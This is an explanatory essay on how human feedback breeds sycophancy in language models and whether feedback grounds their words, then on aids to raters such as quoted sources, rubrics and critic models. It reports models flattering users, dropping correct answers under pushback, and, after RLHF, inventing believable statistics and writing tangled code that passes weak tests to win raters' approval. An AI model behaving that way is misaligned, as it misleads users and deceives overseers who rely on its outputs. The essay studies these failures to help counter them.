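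- When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer along with the question, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.
- When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked.

In the last test, the assistants had clearly stored the relevant fact but failed to use it. Sycophancy can therefore undo what feedback is otherwise good at, which is drawing out stored knowledge.

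To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used to train reward models for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Raters favoured truthful answers, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the best predictors of their choices.

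No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training with a weak KL penalty can greatly exaggerate even a small preference.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how often a reward model rates a convincing false answer above a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write thousands of answers agreeing with each, and used a reward model to select the most convincing. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

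Crowd workers usually chose the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five workers judged each pair without internet access, so they had to rely on what they knew. They were also judging replies to someone else's mistake, which should make it easier to prefer a correction than if they held the mistaken belief themselves.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling made the assistant less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about poets. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant repeated users' mistakes more often and made more biased comments. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

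*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition for when preference training increases sycophancy: agreeing answers must be over-represented among the answers that score highest. This condition can hold even when raters prefer the truth on average. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, and each gets a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user. A fifth of these are charming enough to get 2 and the rest get 0, so agreeing answers average only 0.4. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the ideal trained model agrees 46% of the time, down from 50%. With a strength of 0.2, it agrees 97% of the time because the few charming answers dominate. Light and heavy training against the same reward model can therefore push sycophancy in opposite directions.

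### Convincing raters of wrong answers

If training teaches a model to win approval without being right, raters should approve more of its answers even though no more of them are correct, and they should approve more of the wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story but had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

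For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and another based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests of its problem, which imitated how the students checked programs. These are the results, with the last column covering only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

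| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. With the reward based on arguments, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They were trying at least as hard as before, since on the programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF.

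The trained story model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and made up more believable evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code too tangled to read easily, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests, while the earlier model's typically failed the first.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these experiments. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories. So the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which left persuasive writing as the main thing to reward. When they reran the original set-up, the model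 gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model that could handle it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the stories. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters, the training with the other story reward or the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

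Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they argue that many developers shorten texts this way, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates the situation of real raters, who don't have time to check long documents.

The human results still show that this training made wrong answers more convincing to people who could consult the story. But they don't show that ordinary RLHF does so, because the paper never mentioned the missing stories. Together, the experiment and its correction show that the training's effect depends heavily on whether the source of the reward can check the answer, as Lang and colleagues' theory of raters with a partial view would predict. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled raters far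 less often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

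OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs signal probably contributed, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

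A signal can do this without being wrong most of the time. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan earns 1 point from the main signal and none from users, while flattery earns nothing from the main signal and 1.5 points from users. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, honesty wins by 0.8 to 0.3. If the two have equal weight, flattery wins by 0.75 to 0.5. (OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.)

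Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from hired raters' judgements because they come from the person the answer flatters or contradicts, often before that person knows whether the advice was any good. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal. A forum post with a similar title, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

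Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It has since promised to add such tests, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when users react well.

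OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI has published no experiment that separates their effects. The case is good evidence that a company can make a model more sycophantic by changing its rewards, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone were responsible.

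### Where sycophancy comes from

Two papers from 2026 measured sycophancy at each stage of training, using open models whose developers had published intermediate versions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

- The test of facts asked mathematical and medical questions, then challenged the answers with increasingly forceful objections. It counted how often the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one.
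- The opinion test counted how often the model sided with the views of a user who had just described them.
- The advice test counted how often the model validated the user, avoided giving direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise, and also how often it excused users whom other people had judged to be in the wrong.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final |
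|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Facts | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Facts | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
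| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. On the test of facts, which matters most for passing on knowledge of the world, preference training lowered sycophancy in two of the three models. Learning from demonstrations lowered sycophancy about facts in all three models but raised it on the other two tests, often steeply. The largest rise after the demonstration stage was in OLMo 3's sycophancy about opinions, and it came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

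Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal numbers that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly different training data activated it. The data sets that activated it most strongly all consisted of demonstrations, though the researchers caution that this doesn't prove those data caused the behaviour. It also doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. OpenAI mentions in its account that demonstrations can come from existing models as well as people, so a new model could pick up habits that an older one learned from raters.

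Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the user's claim pushes the model and on how firmly the model held its answer:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the claim − lead after it

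If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggestion 10%, its answer leads by 2.1 (the natural log of the ratio). A push of 1.5 toward the suggestion leaves the answer unchanged. If the probabilities are 50% and 25%, the lead is only 0.7, and the same push changes the answer. A model can therefore seem less sycophantic after training just because it has become more confident.

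With this measure, Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model was already influenced by claims in the prompt, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without naming another, pretrained models mostly kept it. Every model with further training dropped right answers more often than the pretrained model it came from, even when the two had been equally confident. When the user did name another answer, most of the trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones, which suggests they were complying rather than weighing evidence.

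That seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that pretrained models gave up right answers most often, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues supported their objections with arguments and citations and had another model judge free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and fixed options. Both papers studied small open models, so neither shows how users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected GPT-4o. Together they show that preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy, and that removing it wouldn't eliminate sycophancy.

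### Changing the data or the reward

Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic without collecting new labels. Before each conversation it scored, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling consistently gave less sycophantic answers with this version than with the ordinary reward model. The reward model could evidently detect many of the sycophantic answers, but its ordinary scores didn't penalize them enough.

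In another experiment, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth would have had to pick a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. The ordinary Claude 2 reward model picked one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

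Fresh comparisons can also help, because they cover the kinds of answers the model has recently learned to write. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the true score. They assumed α and β stay the same in every round, and didn't test the prediction. New labels can't correct an error that raters keep making.

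Yao and colleagues mention that other researchers subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. If the penalty is larger than the reward an answer gains by agreeing with the user, it reverses the preference for that answer. But it is difficult to decide when to apply the penalty. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict even a user who correctly says that China grew the most rice in 2020. To penalise only agreement with false claims, the developer has to know which claims are false.

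## Whether feedback makes a model's words refer to the world

A model that has learned to please its raters can still write many true sentences, but this doesn't settle whether those sentences are about anything independently of how readers interpret them. Philosophers raised this question about computer programs decades before today's language models existed, and one recent answer gives human feedback a major role.

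### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, so you would never learn which ones referred to a horse or a river. Harnad thought the programs of his day had the same problem. SHRDLU, a program from 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed instructions, but its word "block" stood for something only because its programmer had decided what it stood for. Harnad asked how a program's symbols could have a meaning of their own, and called this the symbol grounding problem.

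Language models compute with vectors, which training shapes to reflect how people use words. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the difficulty remains, because vectors learned from text capture how words relate to other words, as the dictionary does. They call this new version the vector grounding problem.

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that meaning can't be learned from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It can send a fitting reply to a message about coconuts without knowing that coconuts exist,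 so its messages seem to get all their meaning from the person reading them.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for instance if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Current models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an octopus that nobody ever detects. Their version of the argument doesn't depend on bad answers, because even perfect replies might mean nothing to the octopus.

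### Five kinds of grounding

People who say that a model lacks grounding can mean very different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them, which the word "uranium" can illustrate:

- Referential grounding links the word to the metal itself.
- Sensorimotor grounding links it to perceptions and movements, such as the sight of a grey lump or the effort of lifting one.
- Relational grounding links it to other words, such as "element" and "radioactive".
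- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding links it to a store of facts, such as a database that a program can search.

Only the first connects the word to something outside language and the mind, so they think it is the one that matters here. Harnad's remedy was sensorimotor grounding, but that ties one internal representation to another. It doesn't explain what makes the mental picture of a grey lump a picture of uranium.

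To illustrate this, they imagine a model trained to predict the next moment in complete recordings of what people see, hear and do, much as a language model is trained to predict the next token. Such a model would have far more information about the world and would probably talk more sensibly. But it would still learn only from other people's records, not from the things recorded, so the puzzle about reference would remain.

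Connecting a language model to a robot isn't enough to make the model's words refer to the world either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. The language model is not trained on whether the robot found the apple, so the robot's contact with apples doesn't affect whether the model's word "apple" refers to them. Robot models that do learn from the results of their actions are better candidates for having words that refer to the world.

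### What reference requires

Their positive argument uses teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an internal state is about by what it is for. In the standard example, cells in a frog's eye react to a passing fly, and the frog's tongue shoots out. The same cells react to a small pellet. Teleosemantics counts the reaction to the pellet as a mistake, because frogs have these cells only thanks to ancestors that caught flies with them. If a state were instead about whatever causes it, the cells' reaction would be about pellets as well as flies, and the frog could never make a mistake.

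Two conditions follow. The state must carry information about a thing, usually because the thing helped cause it. Evolution or learning must also have selected the state because it carried that information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they fail the second condition because no process selected them for doing so.

Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it. They learned the word from teachers and books, and the chain of testimony leads back to someone who worked with the metal. Language models have no direct contact with uranium either, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a model as one more link in that chain. People wrote its training text, and their dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede one substantial difference from people: models depend on such chains for everything.

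The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. If many people write that uranium is lighter than lead, predicting that sentence counts as a success, although uranium is much denser. A rater who follows an instruction to prefer true answers will mark the sentence down. Training then strengthens whatever internal states help the model avoid such errors, and on this view it does so because those states carry information about metals. The model now has a standard of success that depends on how the world is. When it later gets uranium's density wrong, one of its states has failed to perform its function, much as the frog's cells fail with a pellet.

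The argument also holds for DPO, which uses no separate reward model, provided that factual accuracy helps decide which answer in a pair is preferred.

### How the argument changed

Coelho Mollo and Millière posted the first version of their paper in April 2023, and its argument relied mainly on RLHF. They also suggested that a prompt could supply a temporary standard of success. In an experiment they cite, GPT-3 received a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for them, then produced codes for colours it hadn't been shown. Its success depended on the colours, not just on which words were likely to come next.

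In a 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière replaced RLHF with preference training in general and argued much more fully that pretraining can sometimes be enough. In the abstract of the version published in February 2026, they state the two conditions without mentioning RLHF. In the blog post, they call fine-tuning their most straightforward case and text prediction alone a more tentative one.

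The case for text prediction is that people can describe any one situation in a huge number of ways, and a model would need far fewer parameters to keep track of the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation, even though the loss only measures how well the model predicts the next token.

The clearest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves from written records of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found internal patterns that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed one of these patterns to turn an opponent's piece into the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which shows that the model was using the patterns to predict moves.

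Unlike the web, though, Othello has fixed rules and a small board. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that text prediction can produce reference in limited domains. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) goes further in dismissing the general worry, and argues against both the symbol grounding challenge and the claim that models merely predict words. But it presents its evidence that models have beliefs and desires as only suggestive.

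If pretraining is enough for reference, feedback matters much less to it than the 2023 argument implied. A model that named Ramaphosa as South Africa's president one time in five before feedback would already have been referring to him. Feedback that raised the rate to nine times in ten would make the model more useful but would not change what the name refers to.

### Truth or approval

The argument from feedback assumes that training selects a model's states because they track the facts. But rewards depend on what raters approve of, and experiments on sycophancy show that raters can approve of falsehoods. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) applies the same teleosemantic theory but concludes that pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant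 uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that models represent a class of appropriate text constructed by their makers and don't represent the world directly.

Whether training selects a state in the model because it tracks the truth or because it wins approval depends partly on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose they judge answers to 100 questions and are wrong about ten. If the ten are random slips, the model can't predict them, so a state that tracks the facts earns as much reward as any state could. If the ten are myths that all the raters believe, a state that tracks the facts earns the reward 90 times and one that tracks popular belief earns it 100 times, so training will favour the second. AI safety researchers have long worried about shared errors like these. A passage quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes raters' errors as "regular,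 compactly describable, predictable", and these properties allow a model to learn them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to part of this by arguing that a state can have the function of tracking something and still regularly be wrong about it. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator can be fatal, but their alarm is still about predators. Similarly, a model that often makes things up could still have states whose function is to track the facts.

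That answers the objection that a model with many false beliefs, or something like beliefs, can't refer at all, but it doesn't show which function the training produced. The prey animal's alarm is about predators because real predators explain why the alarm survived, and false alarms contributed nothing to its survival. But a model's false answer earns the same reward as a true one if the rater likes it, so errors can help explain why the model's states are as they are.

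The same difference appears in how the theory usually determines what a signal means. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, gives the example of monkeys that climb trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The first call is about leopards because climbing is the right response to a leopard. The monkeys that hear the call can also be harmed if it is wrong, whereas a rater who approves a false statement about uranium is usually not at risk from the error, having no plans to handle uranium.

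Developers' decisions about which models to keep are closer to the monkeys' case. Customers do act on a model's answers, and a company may withdraw a model that serves them badly, as OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. But such a decision keeps or discards a whole model, so it is a poor explanation of what one pattern inside the model is about.

The frog raises a similar problem. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether its cells represent flies, food or small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand one precise answer from a scientific theory. Their view is easier to accept for the frog, because small dark moving things in a pond are mostly flies, than for human raters, where the dispute is about the difference between what is true and what people approve of.

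They also limit the claim to subjects where training emphasised accuracy. OpenAI, however, told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that helpfulness depends on the world too, because an answer has to work to be helpful. But contractors mostly judged whether an answer looked helpful, without trying it out. The argument is therefore most convincing for facts that raters know or can look up, and weakest for misconceptions they share.

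### Cojocariu's critique

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, raises an objection that applies even when every rater is right. (The article appeared in 2026, in a journal issue dated 2023.) He accepts that training involves real selection and that a causal chain links the world to the model, but he objects that someone other than the model has the contact with the world.

In natural selection, the frog that catches the fly is also the one that survives. With human feedback, the rater has dealt with the world, but training changes the model. The rater reads the text, compares it with what she believes, and scores it. Cojocariu concludes that training selects text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, and that the model is connected to the world only through them.

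He also distinguishes having causes in the world from being coupled to it. The frog's cells stop responding when the fly is taken away. A model's internal pattern for "fire" has real fires among its distant causes, but it wouldn't change if every fire went out.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their new lives change their language. "Outside" soon means a place that kills you, and "heavy" shifts its meaning in weaker gravity. But the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text written by settlers. Cojocariu compares it to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

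The comparison may help his opponents. A map of Earth is no use for finding your way around Mars, but it is still a map of Earth. The story shows that the model's advice would be dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether the model's word "outside" used to refer to the outdoors on Earth. Requiring coupling for every word also seems too strict. Someone who reads about uranium in a library isn't coupled to uranium in the way the frog is coupled to the fly, and a historian isn't coupled in that way to a city that no longer exists.

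Cojocariu's best answer is his account of how children learn. A child has seen, stroked and been scratched by cats before learning the word "cat", so the word attaches to an existing connection with cats. Later words can build on earlier ones. The reader in the library has never encountered uranium, but has handled metal and felt heat. On this account, a language model learns words only from other words, without any earlier experience of the things they refer to.

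The dispute is therefore about whether a chain of testimony can make a system's words refer to the world when the system has no first-hand contact with anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions don't require such contact. Cojocariu thinks this is a gap in the theory, which philosophers developed for animals that always had such contact. The uranium example can't settle the dispute, because everyone who learned about uranium from a book had already had first-hand contact with many other things.

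Evidence from inside models doesn't settle the question either. Cojocariu reports that sentences about particular encounters, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", cluster more tightly in models' internal representations than general ones such as "dogs are social animals". A supporter of reference could take this as a sign that the model tracks the difference between meeting dogs and theorising about them, but Cojocariu attributes it to the writers of the text, who had met dogs. He holds that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from sufficiently good mastery of text, so no improvement in a model's answers could count against his view.

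### Doubts about the whole approach

Some people think that no causal history could produce meaning. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle.

Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree with the objection's point about understanding. They claim only that internal states can represent things, as some brain cells represent edges in a scene without understanding edges. A thermometer that shows 15 degrees in a room at 20 is wrong about the temperature, though it understands nothing. The objection also needs the premise that nothing can have meaning without a mind behind it. A second commenter, who sympathised with the first, asked how the chemicals in a human brain come to mean anything. Anyone who rules out causal explanations of meaning in machines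 needs a different explanation for meaning in brains.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. They also reject the suggestion that a model could get its meanings by deferring to other speakers, as people do when they leave the exact meaning of a technical word to experts. If they are right, marking a model's answers true or false won't make its words refer to the world unless it also gives the model the required intentions. The octopus argument also depends on intentions, because Bender and Koller define meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate.

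Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that theories made for animals may not suit neural networks. They also raise the possibility that models represent things other than those our words refer to. Training rewards whatever helps with prediction or approval, so a model's state for "uranium" might track some mixture of the metal, its dangers and the tone in which experts write about it. The model could then use the word correctly nearly all the time without meaning exactly what a chemist means.

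### Referring to uranium and being wrong about it

A model can be wrong about a thing only if its words refer to that thing, so a model that invents facts may still be using words that refer to the world. Suppose a model writes that uranium is lighter than lead. If its word "uranium" refers to the metal, the model has made a mistake about uranium. If the word refers to nothing, the model has said nothing true or false about uranium, and only its readers have been misled.

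*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that good performance does not require reference, since a system can be competent at tasks about the world without representing it. For example, a model that tracked only what well-informed people believe about uranium would give mostly correct answers about uranium.

Training can also affect reference and reliability differently. Tian and colleagues' confidence method made a model's biographies more accurate, but it measured only the model's agreement with itself, so it could hardly have given the model's states a new function of tracking the facts. Lin and colleagues trained a model to prefer biographies written from documents, a standard much closer to one set by the world, but the model became less accurate.

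## Feedback that checks answers against the world

Raters have to find out whether a model's answers are true. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers missed most errors in confidently worded answers, even though they had been told to look facts up. Developers have therefore tried giving raters more help, such as quotations, specialists' checklists, another model's criticism or the outcome of the model's advice. They have also replaced raters with fact-checking software.

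### Quotations a rater can check

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to look things up before answering. The model could search Bing, follow links and copy passages in a text-only browser. It then wrote an answer from the passages, and raters saw the answer and passages together. A rater who has never studied optics can't easily say whether an explanation of rainbows is right, but can check whether the passages support it. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes raters' judgements more accurate and more consistent with each other.

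WebGPT learned to use the browser from about 6,000 demonstrations, and a reward model then learned to score answers from about 16,000 comparisons. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative.

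But the raters saw only the passages the model had chosen. Nakano and colleagues point out that this rewards a model for choosing passages that will convince raters, even if those passages don't fairly represent the evidence. In answer to one TruthfulQA question, WebGPT wrote that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Its sources for such claims were unreliable.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind that had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Its software let the model copy quotations only from pages it had retrieved, so it could pick a misleading quotation but couldn't invent one. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that it was true. A reward model was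 then trained on about 33,000 rated pairs. Both the raters and the reward model were shown the quotation without the rest of the page.

GopherCite's answers passed both checks on 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its answers lowest, the pass rates on the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

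On TruthfulQA, however, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Gopher, the underlying model, had scored 21.2% without quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters had instructions to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Their comments suggest that they knew these answers were false, but they accepted some anyway because the quotation seemed to match.

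A deeper problem, according to Menick and colleagues, is that a model that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the right answer if no web page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. This is reporting bias again, since people rarely write down what everyone knows. GopherCite did correctly reject the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because enough people believe it that others have written articles refuting it. Quotations therefore help raters more with facts that somebody had a reason to state than with the everyday knowledge that training text already lacks.

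### Checklists from specialists

Even a good quotation may not help a rater who doesn't know what a safe answer should include. A rubric supplies that knowledge as a weighted list of things an answer should contain or avoid. A specialist can write the rubric once, and a language model can then use it to grade thousands of answers. HealthBench, a 2025 test of models' answers about health, uses rubrics written by physicians.

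A simple way to turn a rubric into a reward is

reward = total weight of the items the answer meets / total weight of all items

Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. A physician's rubric might give 5 points for the maximum daily dose, 3 for a warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and 2 for advice to get help after an overdose even without symptoms. An answer that leaves out only the warning scores 0.7. A rater without medical training might miss the omission. The model in training still receives only a number, but that number now reflects some of the physician's knowledge.

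Specialists' time is expensive, so developers have looked for ways to use less of it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training on questions in medicine and science for which few human-written rubrics existed. OpenAI's models instead wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, based on the reference answer that already came with it. Any expert knowledge therefore has to come from the reference answers.

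In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model writes its own reference answer, then derives a rubric from it. For two of the three models tested, training on these rubrics worked about as well as training on HealthBench's physician-written ones. For all three, it worked better than having a judge decide whether an answer matched the reference.

This suggests that the models already stored much of what the physicians looked for, and that the rubric mainly helped the models use it. The result is weaker evidence about knowledge that only the physicians have, because a model that has never learned what cold remedies contain won't put the warning in its own rubric.

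The judge can also misapply a good rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a failure called vacuous credit, in which the judge gives points for information that the answer doesn't contain. Sometimes the judge still gave the points after the researchers had removed the relevant information from an answer.

Such mistakes can reverse the direction of training. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, makes an answer more probable if it scores above the group's average. Suppose the paracetamol answer without the warning is compared with three answers that score 0.8. Its correct score of 0.7 is below the average of 0.775, so training makes it less probable. If the judge wrongly gives it points for the warning, it scores 1.0 against an average of 0.85, and training makes it more probable.

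### A second model that looks for mistakes

Nobody can write a checklist for every error in advance, and even experienced programmers miss many in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family trained to help people find errors. It receives a question and an answer and comments on specific passages that seem wrong.

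CriticGPT itself learned through RLHF, and here too raters often couldn't tell whether a criticism was correct. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. When they compared critiques of the altered code, they knew of at least one error that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without such altered code did much worse in automatic tests.

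For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code without help, taking about fifty minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. For code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred critiques written by models to human ones 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of those errors, so they were probably easier to catch than the ones that usually go unnoticed.

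McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the person decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater rechecked "flawless" answers without criticism, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference must arise because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and its comments could also have swayed the people reading them.

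The drawback is that CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a real bug and more likely to include a false one. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write many critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

where a larger m favours longer critiques. They don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

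False alarms matter because most code that a rater sees may be sound. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug. If a critic flags 8 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 sound programs, 18 of its 26 alarms are false. A rater who believed every alarm would mark down more sound programs than buggy ones.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments removed many of them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. But McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on such reviews writes better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the labels, and hiring more raters who use the same critic wouldn't average out those biases.

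### Rating advice after the outcome

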